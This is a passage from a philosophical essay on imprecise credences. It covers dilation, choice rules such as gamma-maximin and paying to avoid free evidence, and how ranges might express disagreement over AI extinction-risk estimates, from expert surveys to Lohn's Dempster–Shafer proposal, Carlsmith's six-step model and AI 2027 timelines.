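Roger White used a similar case to argue that dilation discredits ranges altogether. Jack has a coin that you know is fair. He knows whether some claim A is true, but you know nothing about A. He paints over both sides of the coin and writes whichever of "A" and "not A" is true on the heads side and the other on the tails side. Then he tosses the coin in front of you. If it lands with "A" showing, it has landed heads exactly if A is true, so your credence in heads has to equal your credence in A, which is the widest possible range. If "not A" is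 showing, your credence in heads has to equal your credence in not-A, which is just as wide. White found it absurd that you could know this in advance and still have a credence of exactly 1/2 in heads before the toss.

Some theorists would avoid dilation by changing how ranges respond to evidence. Bradley and Steele don't think dilation is a good reason to give up generalised conditioning, and ask instead which rules of choice handle it well.

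### The committee and the later choice

A gamma-maximin agent handles this badly. Once she knows the urn, the lowest expected gain from the bet is −1, so she refuses it. A sophisticated chooser foresees this refusal and values learning at 0. If she pays a fee to stay ignorant, she will take the bet, which is worth 1 minus the fee. She therefore prefers to pay any fee below the bet's full value of 1. The same foresight that protected her in Elga's two-bet case leads her to pay here.

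The width of the range matters only in whether the range extends below 25%, the chance of black at which the bet breaks even. If she knew that each urn's chance of black was between 30% and 70%, she would bet after learning and would pay nothing to avoid learning. With a range of 20% to 80%, the lowest expected gain after learning is −0.2, so she would refuse the bet and would again pay any fee below 1 to avoid learning.

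Bradley and Steele explain her behavior by picturing a representor as a committee. Mrs. Black is certain that all the black marbles are in X, and Mr. White is certain that they are all in Y. The other members hold every view in between. Under gamma-maximin, the committee will refuse the bet because of Mr. White if the urn turns out to be X, and because of Mrs. Black if it is Y. All the members can foresee this, so they all vote to pay the fee.

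Yet each member has a sharp credence, so Good's theorem applies to each. Mrs. Black would like to learn the urn and bet only on X, and Mr. White would like to learn it and bet only on Y. The table gives the expected gain from learning, without any fee, for each way the committee might then bet.

| After learning, the committee bets | Mrs. Black | A member who thinks the urns are alike | Mr. White |
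|---|---|---|---|
| Whichever urn it is | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only if it is X | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Only if it is Y | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Never | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every member can find a row worth at least 1, so every member would rather learn than pay if he or she controlled the later choice. None of them will control it, so this preference doesn't conflict with their unanimous agreement to pay. Bradley and Steele compare this to Odysseus, who would most like to sail past the sirens untied and stay on board, but has himself tied to the mast because he knows he would jump.

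Good's theorem depends on the same kind of trust in one's later self. Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information* points out that the theorem assumes the agent is certain she will update by conditioning. If she doubts this, rationality can require her to reject free and relevant information, even though her credences are sharp. So agents with imprecise credences aren't the only ones who may pay to avoid free evidence. But Neth's agent doubts that she will update as she should, while the gamma-maximin agent expects to follow her own theory perfectly.

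The committee could also avoid paying if its members could bind themselves at the start to the plan in the top row of the table, which is to learn the urn and bet regardless. They would all vote for this plan, because they agree that it is worth 1, more than they can get by paying any fee. In general, a person who receives free evidence can ignore it and choose any option she could have chosen without it. Paying a fee to avoid the evidence and then choosing an option is therefore worse, by exactly the fee, than learning the evidence and choosing the same option, so a resolute chooser won't pay under any of the four rules.

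Bradley and Steele don't take this way out, because they accept sophisticated choice. Epstein and Schneider's repair would also remove the motive to pay, but it has a serious drawback. To make the representor rectangular, the agent has to add a function on which both urns hold only white marbles, though she knows that there are ten black ones. Black could then have any probability from 0 to 1 before she learns anything. She would refuse the bet from the start, so she would no longer have a reason to pay to stay ignorant.

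### What the permissive rules allow

Under the non-dominated-set rule, an agent who has learned the urn may either bet or decline, so she can't predict from the rule alone which row of the table she will end up in. Earlier authors had found much the same results as Bradley and Steele in particular problems. Teddy Seidenfeld examined gamma-maximin and E-admissibility in 2004, and he, Joseph Kadane and Mark Schervish described a very similar case in 2008. But Bradley and Steele thought nobody had clearly explained how to work backwards from a later choice that the rule leaves open.

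They propose to keep every possibility. For Mrs. Black, learning is worth −0.5, 0, 1 or 1.5, and one option beats another only if its lowest possible value is higher than the other's highest. With a fee of 0.1, staying ignorant is worth 0.9 to her, which is neither above 1.5 nor below −0.5, so neither option beats the other. The rule forbids an option only if it loses for every member, so it permits her both to learn and to pay to stay ignorant. E-admissibility also permits both.

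Bradley and Steele prove that, in every problem of this form, the rule never *requires* anyone to pay to stay ignorant. Take any member of the committee and any piece of evidence. Given that evidence, the committee can't unanimously prefer another option to the one that member thinks best, so the rule permits that member's choice. The committee might therefore always choose as that member would like. By Good's theorem, this would be at least as good for that member as staying ignorant, so no member can say that staying ignorant is better than learning.

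### Is permission good enough?

Bradley and Steele present the problem as a conflict between three claims:

- Paying to avoid free evidence is irrational.
- Imprecise credences can be rational.
- Every plausible rule for choosing with imprecise credences sometimes allows an agent to pay to avoid free evidence.

They regard giving up the second claim as a last resort (the economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein are more willing to blame the ranges), so they weaken the first. The weaker claim is that avoiding free evidence should never be the only permissible choice. For someone with a sharp credence, this amounts to the original claim, because an option that isn't worse than another must be at least as good. With a range, two options can fail to be equally good even though neither is better.

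This is a reasonable distinction, but the permission is more generous than it may sound. Bradley and Steele mention in a footnote that it extends to any fee below 1.5. An agent who pays 1.4 and then takes the bet has an expected gain of −0.4 under every function in her representor. She could have learned which urn it was for free, declined the bet, and been sure of getting 0. Even gamma-maximin allows fees only up to 1, because an agent who follows it will decline the bet after learning, whereas under the permissive rule she might bet on what Mrs. Black considers the wrong urn.

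Bradley and Steele also say that the cases in which the permissive rules allow such payments apparently all involve dilation. On their own method of comparison, dilation isn't needed. Take again the ticket that costs 30 and pays 100 if a dam fails, when the probability of failure is between 20% and 60%. The agent may buy it or refuse it. Suppose she can pay 5 to decide now, or decide for free after hearing a football score that has nothing to do with the dam. At 60%, paying and then buying is worth 25, while waiting and then refusing is worth 0. Waiting is therefore not better than paying across the whole range of probabilities, and the rule permits her to pay 5 to avoid hearing the score. This happens because the rule leaves open what she will do about the ticket, and so can't rule out that she will do something worse if she waits. She isn't avoiding the evidence in any interesting sense.

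The guarantee that she never *has* to pay is fragile for the same reason. It depends on her treating her later choice as completely open. Suppose she knows that she wavers over such bets, as Mahtani thinks people with ranges typically do, and that she will be as likely to bet as to decline whichever urn it is. She can then average the four rows of the table, which gives 0.5 for every member of the committee. Paying 0.1 to stay ignorant is worth 0.9 to every member, so the non-dominated-set rule now requires her to pay. Bradley and Steele's proof doesn't cover this case, because it relies on the best outcome that might follow learning, and here she has an opinion about how likely that outcome is.

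Bradley and Steele think that no plausible rule can forbid these payments altogether, partly because of an argument Seidenfeld gave in 1988. The argument concerns two principles of standard decision theory, ordering and independence. Ordering requires an agent to rank all her options. Independence requires that if she prefers one option to another, she still prefers it when a coin toss might replace whichever option she chooses with some third option. Gamma-maximin satisfies ordering but violates independence.

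The gamma-maximin agent who tossed a coin for a bet on or against H is an example. Suppose she can trade the bet on H, but not the bet against it, for a sure 0.3. Before the toss she prefers to keep whichever bet she gets, because keeping it guarantees her an expected gain of 0.5, while planning to trade the bet on H could leave her with an expected gain of as little as 0.15. If she then gets the bet on H, she prefers the 0.3. She would therefore pay up to 0.35 to choose before seeing how the coin lands. Seidenfeld's argument shows that any sophisticated chooser whose preferences reverse in this way will pay something to remain ignorant. Bradley and Steele conclude that defenders of ranges should give up ordering instead, as the permissive rules do.

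But at least one rule that leaves options unranked seems to forbid the payments. If we apply Sud's rule to plans that can depend on what the agent learns, it never permits paying to avoid the evidence. No probability function ranks that plan best, because learning the evidence and then ignoring it is always better by the amount of the fee. Moss's agent won't pay either, as long as she identifies with the same function throughout, since she is then like a committee member who actually controls the later choice. Bradley would object, as he does elsewhere, that both rules forbid a firm preference for known odds.

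Forbidding the payments also causes a problem. Suppose someone knows that, after learning which urn it is, she will be equally likely to choose either option. She can expect only 0.5 from learning, yet Sud's rule would still forbid her to pay 0.1 for something worth 1. Whether the rule permits the payment depends on a plan that she has no reason to think she will carry out. If she can't change how she will choose later, paying seems a sensible way to guard against that choice. So the first of the three claims looks too strong as it stands, even apart from ranges. Defenders of ranges still have a difficulty, because the later choice she has to guard against is rational by their own rule.

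### Deferring to an informed self

An agent can value evidence without wanting it before every choice. Molinari (2023), in *Trust the Evidence*, suggests that an agent values evidence if she treats the person she would be after learning it as an expert. This condition doesn't depend on any theory of sequential choice.

It is hard to define deference to an expert for someone whose credence is a range. The usual test for sharp credences is that if you suppose the expert's credence in a claim is some number, your own should be the same number. If we simply replace the number with a range, the test gives the wrong result in White's coin case. You know that your informed self will have a credence in heads running from nearly 0 to nearly 1, so you would have to have that range now, even though you know the coin is fair.

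Molinari therefore compares bets instead of ranges. A bet is favorable for someone if it has a positive expected gain under every function in their representor. On his principle of Strong Total Trust, you defer to an expert if, supposing that the expert finds a bet favorable, you find it favorable too. He proves that people who update by generalised conditioning always defer to their informed selves, provided that each of their functions gives every possibility some chance. If your informed self would find a bet favorable only after certain pieces of evidence, then under each of your functions the bet has a positive expected gain given each of those pieces, and so also given that one of them is true.

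In cases of dilation, the principle requires very little. After learning the urn, the agent finds neither the bet on black nor the opposite bet favorable, so her earlier self has no favorable judgment of either bet to defer to. She can therefore trust her informed self perfectly and still be willing to pay to avoid the evidence. Molinari accepts this, and claims only that people with imprecise credences value evidence in a weaker sense than people with sharp ones.

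He also restates the principle in a way that suggests a useful policy. Suppose a sealed box contains whichever of two options your informed self prefers, or a fixed default if she has no definite preference. If you defer to her, you prefer the box to the default whenever they might differ. An agent could therefore take as her default the choice she would have made without the evidence, and depart from it only if the evidence makes another option better under every function. In the marble case, she would learn which urn it is and still bet.

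Whatever she learns, this policy either leaves her with her original choice or gives her something that every function ranks higher. Free evidence therefore can't make her expect to do worse. The policy requires her to favor one of two unranked options merely because she chose it earlier, which Elga would find as mysterious as Plan. But the permissive rules allow it, since she never chooses anything they forbid. A gamma-maximin agent would have to break her own rule to follow it.

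### Dilation in the laboratory

People may not respond to dilating evidence as gamma-maximin predicts. Shishkin and Ortoleva (2019), in *Ambiguous Information and Dilation*, asked people to value bets on an urn with known odds, then gave them a message about the outcome. The message's truth depended on a draw from a second urn, whose mixture was unknown. As with the writing on Jack's coin, nobody can tell how far to trust the message, so the standard models predict that a sharp credence in winning will become a range. They also predict that people who are averse to ambiguity will then value the bet less, and that people who seek ambiguity will value it more.

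The participants who sought ambiguity did value the bet substantially more after the message, but those who were averse to it didn't change their valuations (Shishkin and Ortoleva, *Ambiguous information and dilation*, *Journal of Economic Theory*, 2023). Participants didn't ignore such messages in general, since they reacted strongly to them when the bet itself was on an urn with unknown odds.

The result for the ambiguity-averse participants matters most here because gamma-maximin is supposed to describe them. They behaved as if they had learned which urn the marble came from and bet anyway. Someone who expects to react like that has no reason to pay to avoid the message. But the finding is about how people value bets after a message, so it is only indirect evidence about what they would pay to avoid one. We also can't tell from it whether they kept a sharp credence in winning, or had a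 wider one and chose not to act on it.

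## Estimates of AI extinction risk restated as ranges

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute asked two small groups of forecasters how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The initial median forecast was 0.10% in one group and 25% in the other. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues investigated why people who had thought hard about the question disagreed so much.

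Each group had 11 members. The "skeptics" were two domain experts and nine superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The "concerned" were all domain experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy (the study's funder) and others in the effective altruism community. After eight weeks of reading and discussion, the skeptics' median was 0.12% and the concerned group's was 20%. The Institute chose people because they disagreed, so the gap shows how far informed people can differ, but not how opinion is spread among experts generally.

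The question covered both extinction and an "unrecoverable collapse", in which the world economy stays below 1 trillion dollars a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. The deadline also mattered a great deal. When the Institute asked about the next thousand years, and about a wider set of outcomes that included losing half the population, the medians were 30% for the skeptics and 40% for the concerned. Both groups also thought that very powerful AI would probably arrive by 2100. So they disagreed mostly about how soon a catastrophe could happen and how severe it could be.

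### Newer figures

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a panel's forecasts, collected between May 19 and June 10, 2026, of whether AI will cause a catastrophe that kills over a tenth of the world's population within a five-year period. The median expert gave this a probability of 2% by 2100 if AI progress is slow until 2030, and 10% if it is rapid. In the slow scenario AI is no more than a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. These figures can't be compared directly with 0.1% and 25%, because civilization could still recover from a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity.

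AI Impacts, which has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, published its latest results in September 2026 from answers collected in December 2024. The median researcher put the risk at 10%, and the mean was 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for the 2023 survey. The question was about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with no deadline. Only about a tenth of the invited researchers replied, and researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented.

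Wording can greatly affect such answers. In the same survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked instead about automating every occupation, the 50% date was 2098. The reason for the gap isn't clear.

The answers were also more than 18 months old when AI Impacts published them. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers wanted to slow or stop frontier AI development. In AI Impacts' survey, 34% preferred a slower pace, though the two surveys may have asked different questions.

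### A spread of opinion is not yet an imprecise credence

Combining the Institute's two medians gives a range of 0.1% to 25% for the risk. This range would suit an onlooker who takes both groups seriously and sees no good way to weigh one against the other. It does not describe the forecasters' own views, because each gave an exact number, and a skeptic who said 0.1% was not also allowing for 25%.

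That onlooker has to decide whose opinions to include. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* gives quartiles of 1%, 10% and 25% for a December 2024 survey, apparently the one by AI Impacts. A range from 1% to 25% leaves out as many as half of the researchers. If the onlooker includes everyone, the range extends to 100%, and no evidence can lower its top, because a probability function that starts at 100% stays there. Any cut-off between these two choices looks arbitrary.

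The panel's 2% and 10% are probabilities conditional on slow and rapid progress respectively, so they aren't the ends of an imprecise credence either. Someone who accepted both figures but had an imprecise credence in rapid progress would get a range for the overall risk. Suppose, for simplicity, that progress can only be slow or rapid, and that the probability of rapid progress is r. The overall risk is then 0.02(1 − r) + 0.10r, or 0.02 + 0.08r. If r can be anything from 10% to 60%, the risk runs from 2.8% to 6.8%.

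Some forecasters give only a lower bound. In an interview published in 2026, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of human extinction at no less than 10%, as SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports. He probably didn't mean that every number from 10% to 100% was equally open to him.

Survey forms can also create ranges that nobody holds. At a public event at Harvard, the audience answered in bands, and the median answer beforehand was 40% to 60%. The organizers also reported a mean of 50.5%, which required giving each band a single value. Someone with a sharp credence of 47% would tick the same box as someone who thought the evidence supported nothing more exact than 40% to 60%.

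### Evidence for, evidence against, and ignorance

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) suggests asking experts for the probability of an AI catastrophe, and also how strong the evidence is that it will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think these probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy, but Lohn would keep them.

Lohn explains the idea with a six-sided die. You have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank, and know nothing about the other three. At least one of the six sides has a star, and at most four do. Lohn calls the lower fraction, 1/6, the Belief in a star, and the upper fraction, 4/6, its Plausibility.

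For AI catastrophe, he divides an expert's judgment into three parts that add up to 1:

- C, certainty that the catastrophe will happen
- N, certainty that it won't
- I, ignorance.

Belief is C, and plausibility is C + I, which is everything except the evidence against. The die is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6] in this notation. Glenn Shafer set out the mathematics, known as Dempster–Shafer theory, in a 1976 book.

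The theory is most natural when the evidence is about a source instead of the event itself. In Lohn's example, a witness who is 80% reliable accuses Colonel Mustard of murder. This supports a Belief of 80% in Mustard's guilt. The remaining 20% is ignorance rather than Belief in his innocence, because an unreliable witness has told us nothing either way.

### How two groups could share one Belief

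Lohn converts the three parts back to a probability with C/(C + N). He then shows that the Institute's two groups could have the same Belief.

| | C | N | I | Belief | Plausibility | C/(C + N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.05% | 50.05% | 0.1% |
| Concerned | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 0.05% | 99.85% | 25% |

On these numbers, both groups see the same tiny amount of evidence for catastrophe. The skeptics think there is a great deal of evidence against it, while the concerned group thinks there is very little evidence either way. They would then be disagreeing about how much weight the evidence against catastrophe deserves.

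Lohn claims only that this is mathematically possible, and he thinks the study points the other way. The concerned were impressed by how often more intelligent species have driven less intelligent ones to extinction, and the skeptics by how slowly the world usually changes. He infers that the concerned would have a high C and the skeptics a high N. He also says that members of the Institute's team now want more weight given to alternative frameworks such as his (his note 17 cites Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*). Even if they do, that is a reason to try asking for the three parts, but it doesn't justify this way of converting them.

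### Turning three numbers back into one

The conversion to a single number is the weakest part of the proposal because it ignores I, the value assigned to ignorance. Lohn points out that [0.25, 0.75, 0] and [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] both convert to 25%. He reasonably sees this as a reason not to rely on the single number, but it is also a reason to doubt that 25% is the right number for someone who is 99.6% ignorant.

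Lohn's formula gives absurd results when there is no evidence against a claim. Lohn suggests that an expert who is 20% certain of catastrophe might mean [0.2, 0, 0.8], which the formula turns into a probability of 0.2/0.2, or 100%. It also gives a 100% probability that Colonel Mustard is guilty, although Lohn says there is no basis for deciding how far above 80% that probability should be. For someone who knows nothing, the formula gives 0/0, which is undefined.

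One of the die's three visible sides has a star, so 1/3 is a reasonable guess if the hidden sides are like the visible ones. But that assumption becomes harder to defend as the hidden part grows. With [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], Lohn is extrapolating from 0.4% of the evidence to the other 99.6%.

An alternative is to split the ignorance evenly, which gives C + I/2. Philippe Smets, who developed the theory further, recommended this for anyone who has to bet. Lohn comes close to it in a footnote, saying that ignorance is effectively a prior probability of 0.5. For [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], this method gives 49.9%, about twice Lohn's figure. The skeptics in his demonstration would go from 0.1% to about 25%, far higher than the estimate they gave the Institute.

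Splitting the ignorance evenly gives the same result as the midpoint rule, since C + I/2 is halfway between Belief and Plausibility. The result also depends on how we list the outcomes. If we distinguish a takeover by AI from a catastrophe that people cause with AI, there are three outcomes instead of two, and two of them are catastrophes. Two-thirds of the ignorance then counts towards catastrophe, and the same expert's probability of catastrophe rises to 66.5%.

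Lohn's demonstration still works under the new formula. With an even split, the skeptics could have [0.0005, 0.9985, 0.001] and the concerned [0.0005, 0.5005, 0.499]. These give probabilities of 0.1% and 25%, again with the same Belief. But the skeptics' ignorance falls from 50% to 0.1%. Under an even split, ignorance can be at most twice the probability, so a forecaster who gives 0.1% cannot also report knowing very little. Yet many participants in both groups expressed humility about forecasting so far ahead.

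How much the forecasts changed is also some evidence of how firm they were. If the concerned group really were 99.6% ignorant, a little evidence should have changed their forecasts a lot. Suppose an expert with [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] hears from an independent witness who is 20% reliable and says that there will be no catastrophe. Combining the two in the standard way (explained below) gives about [0.0008, 0.2022, 0.797]. On Lohn's formula, the expert's probability falls from 25% to 0.4%. The concerned group's median fell only from 25% to 20% in eight weeks. Perhaps they heard little that was new to them, but it is hard to believe that their original forecast rested on almost no evidence.

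Rosenberg and colleagues measured this firmness more directly, by asking how forecasts would change if certain events happened by 2030. For at least half of each group, they found a question about as informative as this example. A concerned person starts at 25%, with a 20% chance of an answer that would lower this to 6.2% and an 80% chance of one that would raise it to 29.7%, so the average is still 25%. Questions like this measure how much someone expects to learn, even if their credence is sharp throughout.

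### Combining two experts

Lohn also wants to combine the judgments of several experts. In one of his examples, two experts admit no ignorance. Expert A has [0.15, 0.85, 0] and Expert B has [0.2, 0.8, 0]. The first step is to multiply each part of A's judgment by each part of B's.

| Expert A | Expert B | Product | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, 0.15 | Catastrophe, 0.20 | 0.03 | agree on catastrophe |
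| No catastrophe, 0.85 | No catastrophe, 0.80 | 0.68 | agree on no catastrophe |
| Catastrophe, 0.15 | No catastrophe, 0.80 | 0.12 | conflict |
| No catastrophe, 0.85 | Catastrophe, 0.20 | 0.17 | conflict |

The total conflict is 0.12 + 0.17 = 0.29. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and divides the remaining masses by 1 − 0.29 = 0.71. This gives [0.042, 0.958, 0], so Belief and Plausibility are both 4.2%. Yager's rule treats the conflict as ignorance, which gives [0.03, 0.68, 0.29], with a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%.

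(If an expert admits some ignorance, that part is compatible with anything the other expert says. Ignorance multiplied by certainty of catastrophe therefore counts towards catastrophe, and only ignorance multiplied by ignorance remains ignorance.)

Dempster's rule combines the experts' estimates of 15% and 20% into 4.2%, lower than either, because it treats each estimate as a separate piece of evidence against catastrophe. A's odds are 15 to 85 and B's are 20 to 80, and multiplying them gives odds of 3 to 68, or 4.2%. Bayes' theorem gives the same result if both experts started from 50% and then moved down because of different evidence.

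The rule assumes that both experts started from 50%, but nobody has to start there, and perhaps neither expert did. Suppose they both started from one chance in six, or odds of 1 to 5. Then A's evidence lowered the odds slightly, B's raised them slightly, and the combined evidence supports a probability of about 18%.

The assumption of independence is just as doubtful. Experts on AI risk tend to read the same papers and talk to the same people. When experts have assessed the same evidence, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, a kind of geometric averaging. For A and B, we take the square roots of 0.15 × 0.20 and 0.85 × 0.80, which are 0.173 and 0.825, and rescale them to add up to 1. The result is 17.4%, about what one would expect from combining estimates of 15% and 20%.

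The choice of rule matters less when more of the experts' judgment is assigned to ignorance. Lohn supposes that an analyst thinks A and B are each only 30% reliable, and so moves 70% of their judgments into ignorance. Dempster's rule then gives a Belief of 7.8% and a Plausibility of 58%, and Yager's gives 7.6% and 59%. These results depend heavily on the analyst's 30% figure, which is also a guess.

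Lohn acknowledges that the rules can have paradoxical results. A famous example by Lotfi Zadeh, adapted to AI, shows how. One expert gives 99% to no catastrophe and 1% to people misusing AI, while another gives 99% to AI taking over and 1% to misuse. Misuse is the only outcome both consider possible, so Dempster's rule makes it 100% certain. Yager's rule gives misuse a Belief of 0.01% and assigns the other 99.99% to ignorance, which is much more sensible.

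### When Belief and Plausibility bound a probability

Lohn warns that Belief and Plausibility aren't always lower and upper bounds on a probability, and cites a 1990 paper by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. He says that combining conflicting evidence can make this interpretation invalid.

A single judgment [C, N, I] can safely be interpreted as a representor. Dividing I between the two outcomes in any proportion gives a probability between C and C + I, and together these probabilities form a representor that ranges exactly from Belief to Plausibility. In the die example, the probability of a star is 1/6, 2/6, 3/6 or 4/6, depending on what is on the hidden sides.

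Problems arise when we combine judgments. An onlooker who put both A and B in their representor would have a range from 15% to 20%. Dempster's rule gives 4.2%, which is outside this range. Yager's rule gives 3% to 32%, which contains the range but is much wider, even though neither expert thinks the probability could be 3%.

The combined range can exclude a value that both experts allowed even when their evidence doesn't conflict. Suppose A has [0.15, 0, 0.85] and B has [0.2, 0, 0.8], so neither has any evidence against catastrophe. Read as bounds, these are 15% to 100% and 20% to 100%. Both rules combine them into [0.32, 0, 0.68], or 32% to 100%, which excludes 25%. The new lower bound is justified if the two bodies of evidence are independent, because the chance that both are worthless is then 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68, but it isn't justified if A and B have read the same report.

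The two theories also treat total ignorance differently. In a representor, it is the range from 0 to 100%, and generalised conditioning leaves that range unchanged after evidence like the seepage at the dam. In Lohn's notation, it is [0, 0, 1], and combining it with any other judgment gives that other judgment. The inspector's finding was four times as likely if the dam was going to fail, which we can write as [0.8, 0.2, 0], so someone who began with no idea would end up at exactly 80%. This avoids belief inertia, but someone who started from 50% would reach the same answer, and defenders of ranges wanted to avoid assuming 50%.

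Lohn gives policymakers questions to ask, but no rule for deciding what to do with a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. He comes closest when he says that high ignorance could produce alarmingly large Plausibility figures and so motivate stronger policy. But Plausibility is high for anything that nobody has studied. If high Plausibility were enough to justify action, we would have to act against every danger we couldn't rule out, including any that our precautions might cause. An official who adopted his proposal would still need something like gamma-maximin or one of the permissive rules.

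### Carlsmith's six steps

A range can also come from a model. In 2021, Joe Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, published *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which divided the path to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps. He gave each step a probability assuming the earlier ones had happened, so multiplying the six probabilities gives the probability of the whole path. The table adds the results of lowering or raising every step's probability by 10 percentage points, with the last one capped at 100%.

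| Step | 10 points lower | Carlsmith | 10 points higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can build highly capable AI that plans and understands its situation | 55% | 65% | 75% |
| They have strong incentives to build and use it | 70% | 80% | 90% |
| It is much harder to build aligned systems than misaligned ones that still look attractive | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power and do over 1 trillion dollars of damage | 55% | 65% | 75% |
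| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 85% | 95% | 100% |
| **All six** | **1.6%** | **5.1%** | **12.7%** |

Ten points is a small change for any one of these judgments, and few people could justify choosing 40% over 50% for the third step. Yet together these changes make the highest total almost eight times the lowest. The total is most sensitive to the steps with low probabilities. Lowering only the third step by 10 points reduces the total to 3.9%, while lowering only the last step by the same amount reduces it to 4.6%.

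Carlsmith's own estimate soon rose by a similar amount. In May 2022, about a year after he made the report public, he said it was more than 10%. Raising the probability of each of his steps by eight points, with the last again capped at 100%, would be enough to bring the total above 10%. His original figures show how a forecaster can sincerely give an exact total without having much reason to prefer it to one twice as high.

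The range from 1.6% to 12.7% also has a weakness, because it assumes that every combination of values is reasonable, including the one with all six at their lowest. As with the flood and the jammed gate in the dam example, it matters how the steps are related. Suppose someone is unsure only about the third and fourth steps. If both can vary freely by 10 points in either direction, the total runs from 3.3% to 7.4%. But they might think that developers will be more careful the harder alignment is, so that the probability of the fourth step falls by a point for every point the third rises. The total then runs only from 4.4% to 5.4%. Multiplying the ends of a separate range for each step would give the wider range in both cases.

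### A distribution over the risk

Another way to express doubt about Carlsmith's numbers is to put a probability distribution on each step. *"Dissolving" AI Risk*, an analysis posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2022, did this using survey answers. A computer picks a random value from each step's distribution, multiplies the six values, and repeats this many times. The results form a distribution over the total risk, and this distribution can be very wide.

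Someone who accepts the distribution still has a sharp credence in catastrophe, equal to the distribution's average, however wide the distribution is. Suppose each of the six steps is equally likely to have its low or its high value in the table, independently of the others. The possible totals still run from 1.6% to 12.7%, and their average is 5.0%. This is close to Carlsmith's figure, differing slightly because of the cap on the last step. If the steps instead move together, so that all are low or all are high, the average is 7.1%. In either case, the expected benefit of a safeguard that would remove the risk depends on the average of the totals, not on their spread.

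A typical value can be very different from the average. Suppose someone thinks the skeptics, who say 0.1%, and the concerned, who say 25%, are equally likely to have the right probability. That person's credence in catastrophe is the average, 12.55%, but the geometric mean is only 1.6%. Using 1.6% to decide how much to spend on prevention would be a mistake, because this person thinks there is a 50% chance that the risk is 25%.

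The distribution does matter for deciding what to investigate. Someone whose credence is 12.55% because they are torn between the two groups would gain a lot from learning which is right, since their credence would move to 0.1% or 25%. Someone else might have the same credence but expect no discovery to change it, so they would have no reason to pay for research. Sharp credences can represent this difference, as they can for the familiar coin and the untossed one.

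Lohn objects that distributions impose a structure that the evidence rarely justifies. In the two-group example, that structure is the equal weighting of the groups. If w is the weight on the concerned group, the average is 0.1% + 24.9% × w, but the onlooker we began with saw no good way to choose w. They might be willing to say only that w is between 20% and 60%. Their credence in catastrophe would then run from about 5% to 15%, and each value of w would give a different distribution. This set of distributions is itself a representor, so the onlooker still has an imprecise credence and still needs a rule for acting on it.

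## Whether an AI forecaster should give one number

Forecasters who publish their views on AI usually give a single figure, such as a probability or a median date (one they think the event is as likely to come before as after). Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, argued in an online discussion of *AI 2027* that forecasters often shouldn't do this.

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes AI going from doing most of a research engineer's job to outperforming people at every task during 2027. One of the forecasts behind it is for the arrival of a "superhuman coder", a system that can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. The authors' median dates for its arrival ranged from 2028 to 2030.

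The simplest method extends a trend found by METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do. METR estimates how long a task can be, in human working time, before AI fails at it too often. This length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and about every four months from 2024. The method is used to estimate when it would reach roughly a year.

A small doubt about such a trend becomes a large doubt about the date. Suppose that eleven doublings remain. If each takes four months, the milestone is 44 months away, and if each takes five, it is 55 months away. A forecaster with no good reason to choose four months over five has no good reason to choose 44 over 55 either. (The authors' model is more complicated, partly because it lets AI speed up AI research.)

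### Keeping both 40 and 50

DiGiovanni describes a forecaster who wonders what median feels right and thinks of 40, then perhaps 50. The forecaster may have no particular reason to favor either number, or may have reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. In either case, DiGiovanni would keep the whole range from 40 to 50.

He argues that an intuition is only as reliable as the process that produced it, and that people learn to make precise estimates by finding out how their earlier ones turned out. Forecasters of very advanced AI get almost no such feedback, and their disagreements with one another are unusually persistent.

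He isn't asking for wider error bars, because even a very wide distribution has an exact median, and his objection is to that exactness.

DiGiovanni's objection drew two replies from the people he was answering. One commenter thought that it wasn't specific to AI and would count against having a median for any unprecedented event. The other reply was that forecasters have done reasonably well on events that were increasingly unlike anything before. DiGiovanni answered that events can be more or less unprecedented, and that ranges should widen gradually the more unprecedented the event is. Past success shows that people can forecast some things with some precision, but not how much precision is possible here.

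The other reply came from one of the *AI 2027* forecasters, who agreed that nobody can estimate the parameters precisely and that disagreement will continue. The forecaster still thought the work worthwhile because it gives people new ways to think about the question. Putting numbers into a model also shows readers the reasoning more clearly than words alone.

That is a good defense of publishing a model, but it doesn't justify publishing only one number. The forecaster could run the same model with doubling times of four and five months and report both results. DiGiovanni also says that if the forecaster's beliefs are imprecise, a numerical range shows them more openly than an exact distribution does.

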